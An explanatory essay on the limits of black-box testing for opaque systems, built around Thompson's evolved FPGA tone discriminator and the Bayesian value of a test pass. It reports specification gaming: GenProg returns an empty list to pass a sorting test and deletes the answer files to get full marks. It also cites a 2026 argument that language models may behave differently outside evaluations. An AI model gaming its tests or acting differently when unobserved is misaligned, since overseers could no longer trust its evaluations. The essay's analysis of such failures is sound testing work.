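# Can behavioural tests verify a system nobody can explain and whose results do not repeat?

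## What testing is asked to show when nobody can explain how a system works

Behavioural testing, or black-box testing, means judging a system only by giving it inputs and checking its outputs. Engineers test almost everything they build this way, but for most products they also have other evidence, because the people who designed a bridge or a braking circuit can explain how it works and why it should keep working. Two families of methods produce systems without such an explanation. Evolutionary search, which varies designs at random and selects among them, has produced electronic circuits and antennas. Machine learning has produced the neural networks behind image recognisers and chatbots. In both, people state what the product must do and a computer adjusts candidate designs until one does it. The result is often an opaque system, meaning that anybody can observe its inputs and outputs,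 but nobody can explain how it produces the outputs well enough to predict its behaviour.

Suppose a firm sells a chip that sets off a shop's alarm when it detects breaking glass. A buyer tests it on 500 recordings, some of breaking glass and some of other noises, and it classifies every one correctly. The makers cannot explain how it does this, because a search procedure produced the wiring. When they run the procedure again, they get a chip with different wiring that also passes all 500 tests but classifies some other sounds differently. The buyer can safely conclude that the chip she tested handled those recordings on that day, but she is paying for one that will recognise breaking glass in her own shop, for years, amid noises nobody thought to record.

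### Specification, verification, validation, certification

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do. The chip's specification might require it to sound the alarm within a second of glass breaking, and at no other time. The tests use a finite sample of the cases the specification covers, 500 sounds out of an unlimited number.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. *System Verification*, in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, calls for objective evidence that the system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation means showing that the specification captures what users need. SEBoK's *System Validation* gives its purpose as building confidence that the system can do its intended job under specific operational conditions. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, repeated in GlobalSpec's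 *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification. A chip specified to detect the sound of breaking glass could do so every time and pass verification, but fail validation on a street where burglars cut the glass quietly.

Certification is a formal finding by an authority or an independent body that the evidence justifies a stated use. It builds on verification and validation. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* notes, for example, that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence of both.

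### How a design arises that nobody drew

In conventional design, engineers turn the specification into an abstract model and then build the model from known components by known rules. Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, observed that this method had already produced chips with a hundred million transistors, all under the designers' control. Evolutionary design skips the model, and the computer instead repeatedly generates and tests configurations.

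Some chips have wiring that depends on a string of bits a user can load. An evolutionary search for a good string starts with a population of random ones, say fifty. It loads each string and scores it with a fitness function, such as the number of recordings the chip classifies correctly. Selection keeps only the best-scoring strings. Mutation then refills the population with copies of the survivors in which a few bits have flipped at random, and many versions also splice two survivors together. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the best string may score full marks. The method is called intrinsic hardware evolution when engineers run and score every candidate on a real chip instead of in simulation.

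Nobody in this process decides what a given connection is for. The engineers fix some things in advance, such as which output voltages count as one and zero, because they could not compute a score otherwise. But the fitness function specifies only the required relation between input and output. If the task needs some form of memory inside the circuit, the search has to supply it, and no document records where it is. Sekanina concluded that evolution can satisfy a specification although "in general, we do not understand how and why the system performs a computation".

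Training a neural network produces a similar result by a different method. A network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small network has thousands of them, and a large language model has many billions. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times. Unlike random mutations, the changes are calculated, but the error usually depends only on the outputs, and no engineer decides what any single weight should do.

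A system is opaque in this sense when even its makers have no explanation that would let them predict, from a full description of it, what it will do with an input they have not tried. The makers of an evolved circuit can print every bit of its configuration, and the makers of a neural network can print every weight, but they still lack such an explanation. A product whose maker understands the design but keeps it secret is a black box to its buyer, but it is not opaque.

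### Two grounds for trusting a machine

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used a hardware multiplier to explain the limits of black-box testing. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), he asked how anyone could know that the multiplier in his university's computer was correct. It multiplied two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54 multiplications to check, about 18 million billion. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he calculated that at 2^14 multiplications a second, the full check would take 2^40 seconds, or about 30,000 years.

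The same figure means that the machine will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications before it is scrapped. Dijkstra argued that all of them must still come out right, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the machine will perform. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" does not know the values of a and b, and does not want to have to know them. The programmer can ignore those values only if the multiplier is right about every pair.

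People who treat the multiplier as a black box can test only a sample of its inputs, and that sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore ends his section on the reliability of mechanisms with the well-known corollary that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" This overstates a little. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on every one, and this is impractical for the multiplier only because it has too many inputs. Still, one failed test refutes the claim that a system meets its specification, whether or not anyone understands the system, while one passed test rules out only one way the claim could be false.

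Dijkstra's solution in the lecture was to study a system's internal structure until engineers can argue that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". For example, a multiplier can work by shifting and adding. If the adding circuit handles every combination of two digits and a carry, and the carries pass along correctly, then the results for long numbers must also be correct, including numbers nobody tested.

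Older branches of engineering rely on the same step, as the software engineer David Parnas explained when he resigned from a panel advising the United States on missile defence. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that analogue systems are described by continuous functions, so a small change in input causes a correspondingly small change in output. Engineers who keep the components within their normal range can then rule out surprises by mathematical analysis, and testing only has to confirm that the components are within range. Computer hardware lacks this continuity, but it consists largely of many copies of small units, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Software, by contrast, has an enormous number of states and little repetition, and nothing ensures that it treats neighbouring inputs similarly.

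(Parnas's wording asks for slightly more than continuity. A continuous function can be as steep as one likes, so the engineer also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. This matters for neural networks, most of which do compute continuous functions. The bare fact of continuity tells a tester very little about the gap between two inputs that the network got right.)

There are two grounds for trusting a machine. One is a theory of its mechanism, which tests check at a few points and which also covers the cases between and beyond them. The theory also brings in evidence from elsewhere. Engineers have relied on the law relating current to voltage in countless circuits, so confidence in it does not depend on the tests of one braking circuit. The other ground is the test record alone, and for an opaque system that record is the only basis for predicting behaviour in untried cases. If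 the glass detector classifies two similar recordings correctly, nothing known about its mechanism implies that it will classify a sound halfway between them correctly, or that it will behave in a hot attic as it did on a laboratory bench. Sekanina reported a case of this sort from experiments with evolved circuits at very low temperatures. The fitness function, which did not include temperature, stayed the same, but a circuit's behaviour, and with it the score, changed with temperature.

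Much ordinary software falls between systems that people can fully explain and systems that nobody can. Parnas held that even well-structured programs contain surprises, since nobody can keep track of all the conditions that arise when the components interact. Dijkstra calculated that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of roughly p^N. A program with a thousand components, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, therefore has little more than a one-third chance of being correct. Programmers can still trace a surprise to a line of code and a mistaken belief about it, but with an evolved circuit there may never have been a belief to correct.

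Dijkstra concluded in his lecture that once programmers lose their intellectual grip on a product, they will never get it into a state on which others can rely. Taken literally, this rules out every opaque system. But his standard was correctness on every input, and many buyers would accept a system that fails rarely enough under its operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions it meets in real use. Sampling can provide evidence for that weaker claim, but in slides on the certification of software, Parnas (2011) insisted that the distribution of test cases must match actual usage, and added that this is very difficult. He also distinguished four questions that "it passed" does not separate: whether a product has had enough testing, whether it is probably reliable, whether its specification suits the intended use, and whether it is correct.

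### When a result does not repeat

The discussion so far has assumed that a system that passes a test once will pass it again. That assumption began to fail long before machine learning. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) recalled the arrival of interrupts, the signals by which a device such as a printer breaks into a running program. Interrupts came at "unpredictable and irreproducible moments", and programmers used to machines they considered fully deterministic found the change dramatic.

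People who complain that a result "does not reproduce" may mean any of three things.

Run variance is the difference between repeated runs of one fixed system on the same input. A toaster shows run variance if it browns one slice and scorches the next at the same setting. The cause is often an input that nobody recorded, such as the heat left in the toaster from the first slice.

Seed variance is the difference between systems that the same procedure produces from different random starting points. Such systems can do equally well on a test and still differ on unfamiliar problems, just as two pupils can take the same lessons and both get full marks in the exam when one has understood the method and the other has memorised the exercises.

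Copy variance is the difference in behaviour between nominally identical pieces of hardware running the same design. It mainly affects physical devices, because a file of network weights copies exactly. The standard example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip in the 1990s to tell two tones apart.

A tester needs a different experiment for each kind of variance. Playing one recording to one detector a hundred times measures run variance by showing how often the detector passes. The makers must repeat the search or the training to measure seed variance, and load the same design into several chips to measure copy variance.

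The makers of the glass detector ran into seed variance. The 500 passes are evidence about the buyer's chip whether or not anyone can ever make another like it. The second chip weakens any argument from the procedure, of the form "our method makes good detectors, so this one is good". Where the two chips give opposite answers to the same sound, at least one of them violates the specification, and the 500 recordings did not reveal the violation. Machine learning researchers use the word underspecification when many different trained systems pass the same tests equally well but behave differently on other inputs.

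### What the buyer still has to ask

A sample of tests may leave out important cases. Five hundred recordings, for example, may include no double glazing, no hailstorm and no dropped tray of cutlery. Engineers can work out the critical cases for a multiplier from its circuit, but the buyer of an opaque detector has to guess them, or draw recordings from the operational profile (the mix of conditions expected in use) and hope that the profile stays accurate.

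A chip can pass a test for the wrong reason. If every recording of breaking glass came from one studio, and the studio's equipment left a faint hum on the tape, a chip that responds to the hum would get full marks. This is called specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated check in a way that defeats its purpose. The term does not imply cunning, since the search only keeps whatever scores well.

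Behaviour seen in a test may not persist outside it, partly because the test situation can itself be one of the conditions on which the behaviour depends. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem mathematically for language models. Let E be a finite evaluation, and let θ be a hypothesis about how the model behaves in all circumstances, including those outside E. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution P_θ over the data that E can yield. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if P_θ = P_θ′, and E can verify θ only if no other hypothesis yields the same distribution. A good result therefore shows only that the model belongs to a set of candidates that E cannot distinguish and that may differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

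So far, the argument is Dijkstra's sampling problem in statistical terms. It becomes stronger when the model's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with the evaluation, such as the typical phrasing of test questions. More tests with the same phrasing then cannot rule out that the model behaves differently without it. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests useful for detecting concrete failures and bounding behaviour under the conditions the testers set up, but he thinks people should claim no more than that for them.

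Testing is asked to show that a result will carry over to the next run or the next copy. Conventional practice is already strict about this. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA tells engineers who reuse a product to put it through the verification and validation that the new system requires, and not to rely on its "pedigree" from the old one. Engineers who understand a part can at least compare the old conditions with the new and work out which differences should matter. Nobody can do this for an evolved circuit or a retrained network, so the buyer of the second glass detector has little reason to accept the first one's test results in place of its own.

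## The evolved circuit that told two tones apart

The glass detector is fictional, but Adrian Thompson built something close to it at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He used an evolutionary search to wire up part of a real chip until it could tell a low tone from a high one. Then he tested the finished circuit at other frequencies, at other temperatures and on another part of the same chip. He presented the work in 1996 and published it in 1997. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* is still the paper people cite as an example of hardware that nobody designed, though the measurements it reports are less dramatic than the story that grew out of them.

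### The chip and the task

Thompson used a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip with a grid of cells whose functions and connections a user sets by writing bits into a memory on the chip. The XC6216 has 64 rows of 64 cells, and each cell connects to its neighbours on four sides. Each cell contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as an output that is high only when both inputs are high. A cell can also pass a signal from one neighbour to another while its function unit does a separate job. The chip's internal connections run in one direction only, so no string of bits can join two outputs and damage it. Thompson could therefore load random strings without checking them first.

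Thompson limited the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one fixed input and one fixed output, and set the rest of the chip to constant values. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, configured the corner. He called this string the genotype. There are 2^1800 possible strings, a number with 542 digits.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz square wave, a voltage that alternates between high and low a thousand full cycles a second, from a 10 kilohertz one. Ideally, its output would go to 5 volts as soon as one tone was present and to 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock, because a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle. Thompson supplied no clock, and none of the external resistors and capacitors that engineers use to make timers. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while a cycle lasts a thousandth of a second at 1 kilohertz and a ten-thousandth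 at 10 kilohertz. Together, the cells had to measure intervals far longer than the delay through any one of them, and many people expected the attempt to fail.

### How the search scored a circuit

The search began with fifty random strings. To score one, the equipment reset the chip, so that nothing left over from the previous candidate could influence the result, loaded the string and played ten tones of half a second each. Five were at 1 kilohertz and five at 10 kilohertz, with no gaps, in a random order that changed every time. During each tone an analogue integrator added up the voltage at the output pin, so its reading at the end was proportional to the average output during that tone. The score was

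fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

A circuit scores well if its average output for one tone is far from its average output for the other. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so it doesn't matter which tone produces the high output. Thompson left this open deliberately because he thought a task with more solutions was easier to solve.

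The two constants correct a bias in the measuring equipment. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output, like a plain wire, should score zero, because a square wave is high for half the time at either frequency and the average output should therefore be the same for both tones. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The ratio of the constants implies that its readings for a plain wire differed by about 0.7 per cent. When Thompson set both constants to one, that difference gave the plain wire a positive score, and such circuits became what he called "an inescapable local optimum", a design that scores better than all its near variants even though much better designs exist further away. An evolutionary search can get stuck on such a design. Thompson measured the bias and chose the constants so that the plain wire scored exactly zero.

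In earlier experiments he had used a test that looked stricter. The score depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical one from a zero, and the search made no progress. When he averaged the voltage instead, even very small improvements raised the score, so the search could build on them. But an average contains little information about the shape of the output. A circuit that holds 5 volts throughout a tone, except for a few spikes lasting a millionth of a second, gets almost the same score as one with no spikes.

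After each round, the best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with the fittest expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked. The program spliced two parents together with a probability of 0.7, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Each test took five seconds, and 50 candidates over 5,000 generations made 250,000 tests. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

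### Five thousand generations

None of the first fifty circuits could do the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 650, its output stayed mostly high for the low tone but still copied the high tone. By generation 1,100, the output was almost perfectly steady at 5 volts when the low tone was present.

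That half-solution then disappeared. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms for both. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the only remaining defect was rapid flickering during the high tone. The polarity had also swapped, so that the low tone now gave the low output, but this did not affect the score, which ignored polarity. Photographs of the oscilloscope screen at generation 3,500 show perfect behaviour, though rare spikes, too infrequent to appear in the photographs, continued until around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000 and took the best circuit at that point as the final one. Its output switched cleanly when the input changed from one tone to the other, with no delay that he could see.

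The strange waveforms arose because the circuit was not working as a digital device. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally settles at one of two extremes, which people can treat as a one or a zero. Digital designers follow rules that keep this treatment valid, such as limits on when a signal may loop back and affect its own source. Thompson imposed no such rules on the search, and the final circuit has many feedback loops. Continuously varying voltages inside it produce the ones and zeros at its output.

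Two chips of the same model, the XC6216, behave alike as long as a design obeys the digital rules. Thompson noted that their delays and capacitances still differ slightly. The rules exist partly so that designers can ignore such differences, but a circuit that breaks the rules may depend on those differences.

### The cells that could not be switched off

Thompson wanted to know how many of the hundred cells the circuit needed. He first traced every path of wires and function units that led to the output, and discarded everything else. About half of the cells and wires remained.

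He then looked for cells he could freeze without lowering the circuit's score. A program picked a cell at random, clamped the output of its function unit to a constant one or zero, and ran a fitness test longer than the ones used during evolution. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place. Repeating this with other cells built up a set that could all be frozen at once.

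The procedure went wrong in the top-left corner, where clamping any one of several cells lowered the score by less than the noise, so even the longer tests could not detect the harm. The program kept the clamp each time, and the accumulated damage was plain by the end. Thompson had to step in and watch the oscilloscope for several minutes after a new clamp, looking for rare spikes.

When he had clamped as many cells as possible without affecting the behaviour, 32 were left. Some of these, shaded grey in his diagram, had no connected path to the output. He had discarded them in the first step, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. The grey cells near the top-left corner mattered only a little, since freezing one introduced stray pulses or a small delay when the tone changed. A grey cell at the bottom right mattered a great deal. Two active signals crossed it on their way elsewhere, but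 no neighbour used the output of its function unit, and freezing that unused output still degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suggested that the grey cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. (An analysis published in 1999 explained part of this effect.)

Even a complete printout of this circuit's configuration omitted part of the mechanism. An engineer reading the wiring diagram would have removed the grey cells because they appeared to do nothing. That would be correct for an ordinary digital design, where the diagram contains everything that determines the output.

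### Where the circuit kept working

Thompson next tested the circuit on frequencies that the search had never used. At the chip's usual temperature, the output was steady at 5 volts above 4.5 kilohertz and steady at 0 volts below 1.6 kilohertz. In between, it pulsed between the two levels, spending more time low as the frequency fell. Both test tones lay well outside this range. The score did not reward this, because a circuit that responded correctly at exactly those two frequencies and at random elsewhere would have scored just as well.

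He then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. During evolution the chip's case had been at about 31.2°C, varying by 5 degrees either way, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 43.0°C the output for the high tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, less than three degrees below the range, the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts when it should have stayed at zero. Thompson thought this unsurprising. The circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. Warming or cooling the chip therefore shifted the whole frequency response to one side.

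To explore whether the circuit would also work on another chip of the same model, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the fittest in the old region lost about 7 per cent of its score. The score measures a difference between two average voltages, so if the output still swung fully between 0 and 5 volts, the shares of time it spent at the wrong level during each tone added up to roughly 7 per cent. An error of that size could be serious in the use Thompson had imagined for such a circuit, which was decoding binary data sent down a telephone line as two tones.

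Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue there, and after 100 more generations, about seven hours at five seconds a test, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its champion also did worse, but another member worked perfectly.

So one of the fifty circuits was usable in the new region, but nobody could have predicted which one, even with the scores from the old region and the wiring diagrams. Thompson found it by running all fifty again there.

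### How the story changed in the retelling

According to *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account posted by sowbug (2012), the circuit uses 37 of its hundred logic gates. It also claims that five of these have no connection to the rest, yet disabling any one of them leaves the chip unable to tell the tones apart. The paper reports 32 cells, and found that freezing a grey cell usually had a small effect. Only the grey cell at the bottom right was close to essential.

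According to the same account, the circuit did not work reliably on other FPGAs of the same type, and many people remember it as failing completely on every chip but the original. The 1997 paper describes no trial on a second chip. It raises the concern that the circuit would no longer work on one, then reports the 7 per cent loss in another region of the original chip. Further tests, published in 1999, used a different, nominally identical chip and found degraded performance, which fits "did not work reliably" but not outright failure.

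The correction matters for testing. If the circuit did not work at all on any other chip, a buyer would discover the fault on switching it on, but a circuit that loses a few per cent of its score, or flickers when the room is cold, could pass a short acceptance test and go into service.

### What the tests had fixed and what they had left free

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish 1 kilohertz from 10 kilohertz, but the score rewarded only a large difference in average output between those two tones, in half-second bursts, just after a reset. It did not constrain polarity, mechanism, the number of cells or the behaviour at any other frequency.

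Some test conditions varied during the search. The order of the tones changed every time, so no circuit could succeed by depending on a particular sequence. The temperature drifted over a ten-degree range, and the surviving circuits worked across that range. Other conditions varied little or not at all, most importantly the piece of silicon. All 250,000 tests took place in the same corner of the same chip, so the search did not penalise a circuit for relying on a peculiarity of that corner. Thompson therefore proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

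A property that the tests don't constrain can still turn out well. The circuit responded to untried frequencies just as a user would want, but Thompson learned this only by measuring it later, which is also how he found the trouble in the new region.

### Later chips

Few people could repeat the work for many years, because Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 series. Its configuration format was published, which was unusual, and manufacturers later kept such formats secret or encrypted them. A group at the University of Heidelberg built its own chip, an array of 256 programmable transistors. In *On the Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using Building Blocks*, Langeheine, Trefzer and colleagues tried to evolve circuits on it that could distinguish tones of 40 and 200 kilohertz. Their score penalised the squared distance between the output and its target voltage, with an extra penalty for abrupt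 changes, so it controlled the shape of the output more tightly than Thompson's average did. Many runs still got stuck, this time on circuits that held the output at 2.5 volts, halfway between the two targets, whatever the tone.

The Heidelberg group then tested the best circuit from each run 100 times and recorded its worst result. Some circuits scored worse than a constant output of 2.5 volts, which any run could achieve without telling the tones apart. Langeheine and colleagues concluded that these circuits had performed better during evolution but were unreliable when retested. This is run variance, because the same configuration on the same chip gave different results, and a single good score had hidden it. Their best circuits did tell the tones apart, but the outputs had a ripple and never quite reached 0 or 5 volts. The group acknowledged that Thompson's results were better and noted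 that his chip had more resources.

Work of this kind resumed on ordinary commercial chips after hobbyists and researchers had worked out the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) first tested how much copies of a circuit vary, without evolving anything. They designed an oscillator by hand, a chain of cells in which each passes its signal to the next, and loaded the same file onto four boards of the same model in the same room. The oscillator ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 megahertz, so the fastest board was nearly 6 per cent faster than the slowest.

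The oscillator's speed depends on the delays in its chain, which vary between chips, and a designer who knows this can allow a margin or add an adjustment. Whitley and his colleagues also evolved an oscillator, scoring each candidate by 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n the number of pulses counted in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score of 1 after about 75 generations. When they kept sampling its output, the frequency wandered from the target by as much as 100 hertz, which would score 0.01. They suspected, among other explanations, that a one-second test was too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

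They then loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other boards. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kilohertz, a different frequency from the one they had evolved. On its original board, the circuit sped up by several orders of magnitude when heated to 62°C and then went silent. After refrigeration at 7°C, it produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up. It recovered its usual behaviour each time.

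The outright failure in the popular story did happen, but a quarter of a century later, to a different circuit on a different kind of chip. One evolved circuit on three boards is a small sample, and the hand-made oscillator was not built for the same frequency, so the comparison is rough. It still shows that copies can vary in different ways. The hand-made design worked on every board and varied in one respect that its makers could name, whereas nothing indicated beforehand whether the evolved one would run fast, run slow or not run. The variation also slowed the research, because a score from one board might not hold on another, so Whitley and colleagues could not save time by spreading candidates over several boards.

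In 2021 they were still working on the tone task. A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a working tone discriminator on an iCE40, obtained by mapping the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one and repeating Thompson's experiment. A large part of the achievement was reloading the chip over 130 times faster than earlier attempts had. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) wrote that one such experiment can need 250,000 reloads, the same number as in Thompson's run, and calculated that shrinking the configuration files could save more than eleven hours. Whitley also continued the work, with a dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024).

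The 2022 result is good evidence that the procedure can find a tone discriminator on hardware Thompson never used. The new circuit still needs its own temperature tests with the light bulb and the open window.

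## Why a search process finds unintended ways to pass

Thompson's tone circuit came to depend on the one corner of one chip where every test took place, and a circuit can come to depend on any other test condition in the same way. An evolutionary search compares candidates only by their scores, but a score depends on both the candidate and the test conditions, including the measuring instruments, the order of the inputs and the room. If a mutation raises the score by using those conditions, the mutated candidate leaves more offspring, just as it would if the mutation had improved the design as the engineers wanted.

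Tests are only part of what shapes a human designer's work. An engineer designing a logic gate knows without being told that it must work for slow signals as well as fast ones and that its output must be able to drive other gates. A search process lacks this background knowledge, so these requirements affect the result only if somebody builds them into the fitness function or the rules about which designs are allowed.

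### Gates that were right only as tested

Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory set out to evolve circuits that could be manufactured. Their 2004 paper, *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, describes what had gone wrong with earlier evolved circuits.

One was an OR gate, whose output should be high when at least one of its two inputs is high. Two inputs allow only four combinations, so a tester can try them all, which Dijkstra could not do with his multiplier. The search had applied the four in a fixed order: both low, first high, second high, both high. In that order the output has to rise once and then stay high, and the evolved gate did this well. The group later applied a sequence of seven combinations that returned to "both low" after each of the others. The output now also had to fall three times, and it fell very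 slowly. The original test had covered every line of the gate's truth table, but the gate's response also depended on the previous combination.

Another evolved circuit was a NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high. It gave the right outputs when its inputs changed within microseconds, but wrong ones when the group simulated it over seconds. Stoica and colleagues had evolved several circuits like this, which work only if the inputs switch before stored charge drains away. Testing only with slow signals instead produced gates that were too slow.

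An evolved AND gate had trouble driving a copy of itself. During the search, a fixed capacitor stood in for the next stage, and the gate's output was good. When a second copy of the gate replaced the capacitor, the output voltage degraded. A transistor's control terminal draws almost no current, but the search had connected the gate's inputs to the terminals that carry the main current, so the gate drew current from whatever supplied its inputs. This is a serious fault because digital chips consist largely of gates that feed other gates.

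Stoica and colleagues concluded that the conventional tests for classic circuits were not enough for evolved ones. Those tests had been adequate because engineers used them on designs that already met the unwritten requirements.

### The oscillator that was a radio

The faults in the gates lay in behaviour that nobody had measured. A circuit can also score well on the very quantity its makers want by getting it from the wrong place. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a search for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in almost any pattern. He supplied no capacitors, which conventional oscillators use for timing. The score was

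fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 hertz, and otherwise just a.

Here a is the strength of the output and f its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken a ten-thousandth of a second apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max, so their ratio rewards steadiness, and k is a constant of the measuring equipment. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. Layzell rewarded strength on its own, even if the output was only noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search would otherwise have had nothing to improve. He had also foreseen that a stray signal might pass for an oscillation, and the 60 hertz limit excluded the obvious one, the 50 hertz hum of the British mains supply.

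Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and they scored well because the signals stayed steady during the two milliseconds of sampling. The circuit board's metal tracks, connected to an open switch, acted as an aerial. The experimenters had thought of the board and its switches only as a way to connect the components, but the search could use them as part of the circuit.

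Some of Layzell's earlier circuits had stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because they relied on it as a path to zero volts. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, recalled that when researchers had accidentally powered an experiment through a bad wire, repairing the wire often made many of the most promising circuits fail.

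### Loopholes in software

Much evolutionary search runs entirely inside a computer, where it can't exploit stray radio waves but can still exploit the test program or simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose searches surprised them. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files on the same computer. One candidate deleted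 the files, and because of how the test was written, every candidate then got full marks.

In a case from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes on the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but almost immediately had near-perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. These solutions relied on a fault in the simulator. They produced a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over, sometimes to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

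Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection shows how a search can go wrong but is little evidence of how often it does. In one story, Babak Hodjat tested a search system on a multiplexer, a device that selects which of several signals to pass on, and it evolved a solution with apparently too few rules to be correct. The researchers suspected a bug in the scoring, so they ran the solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. It exploited the order in which the software evaluated the rules, which supplied part of the logic. A strange mechanism can therefore be correct, although this one would presumably be at risk if anybody changed the order of evaluation.

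### What a pass is worth

According to Lehman and colleagues, exploiting a loophole in the score is often simpler for evolution than achieving the intended result. If so, more of the designs that pass use loopholes than solve the problem properly, or the loopholes are at least easier to find. Some invented figures show how this affects the value of a test result.

A design is sound if it will do what its users need in the conditions where they use it. Suppose one in a million of the designs a search can reach is sound, every sound design passes the tests, and one in 10,000 of the others passes by accident. Out of a million reachable designs, about 101 will pass, and only one of them will be sound. A design that passes therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being sound.

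Suppose that human engineers submit 1,000 designs, of which 900 are sound. All the sound designs pass, and so does 1 per cent of the 100 faulty ones, which is one design. The probability that a design that passed is sound is then 900/901, or about 99.9 per cent.

Both results come from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If s is the share of designs that are sound and a is the share of unsound designs that pass, then

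P(sound | pass) = s / (s + (1 − s) × a).

The tests in the first example were stricter. They rejected 99.99 per cent of unsound designs, while the tests in the second rejected 99 per cent. The human designs that passed were still far more likely to be sound, because most of the human designs were sound before anybody tested them.

The number of attempts matters as well. If an engineer submits a single faulty design, it will probably fail, but a search goes on until something passes. With the figures above, 250,000 random draws, the number of tests in Thompson's run, would contain about 25 accidental passes on average and have less than a one in four chance of containing any sound design. So a pass from the search is hardly evidence that the design is sound, because the search would have produced a pass even if no sound design had been within reach.

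These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for a given search. The calculation also assumes that the search is equally likely to end at any of the designs that pass. A real search moves by small improvements, which may lead towards a sound mechanism or away from one. The tone circuit responded sensibly to frequencies the search had never used, which suggests that these improvements sometimes lead towards a sound mechanism.

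More testing helps only as far as it separates sound designs from accidental passes. If new tests remove 99 per cent of the accidental passes, about one unsound design remains alongside the one sound design, and the chance that a passing design is sound rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. But the faulty OR gate would still have passed a thousand more tests with the inputs in the old order.

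### How engineers respond

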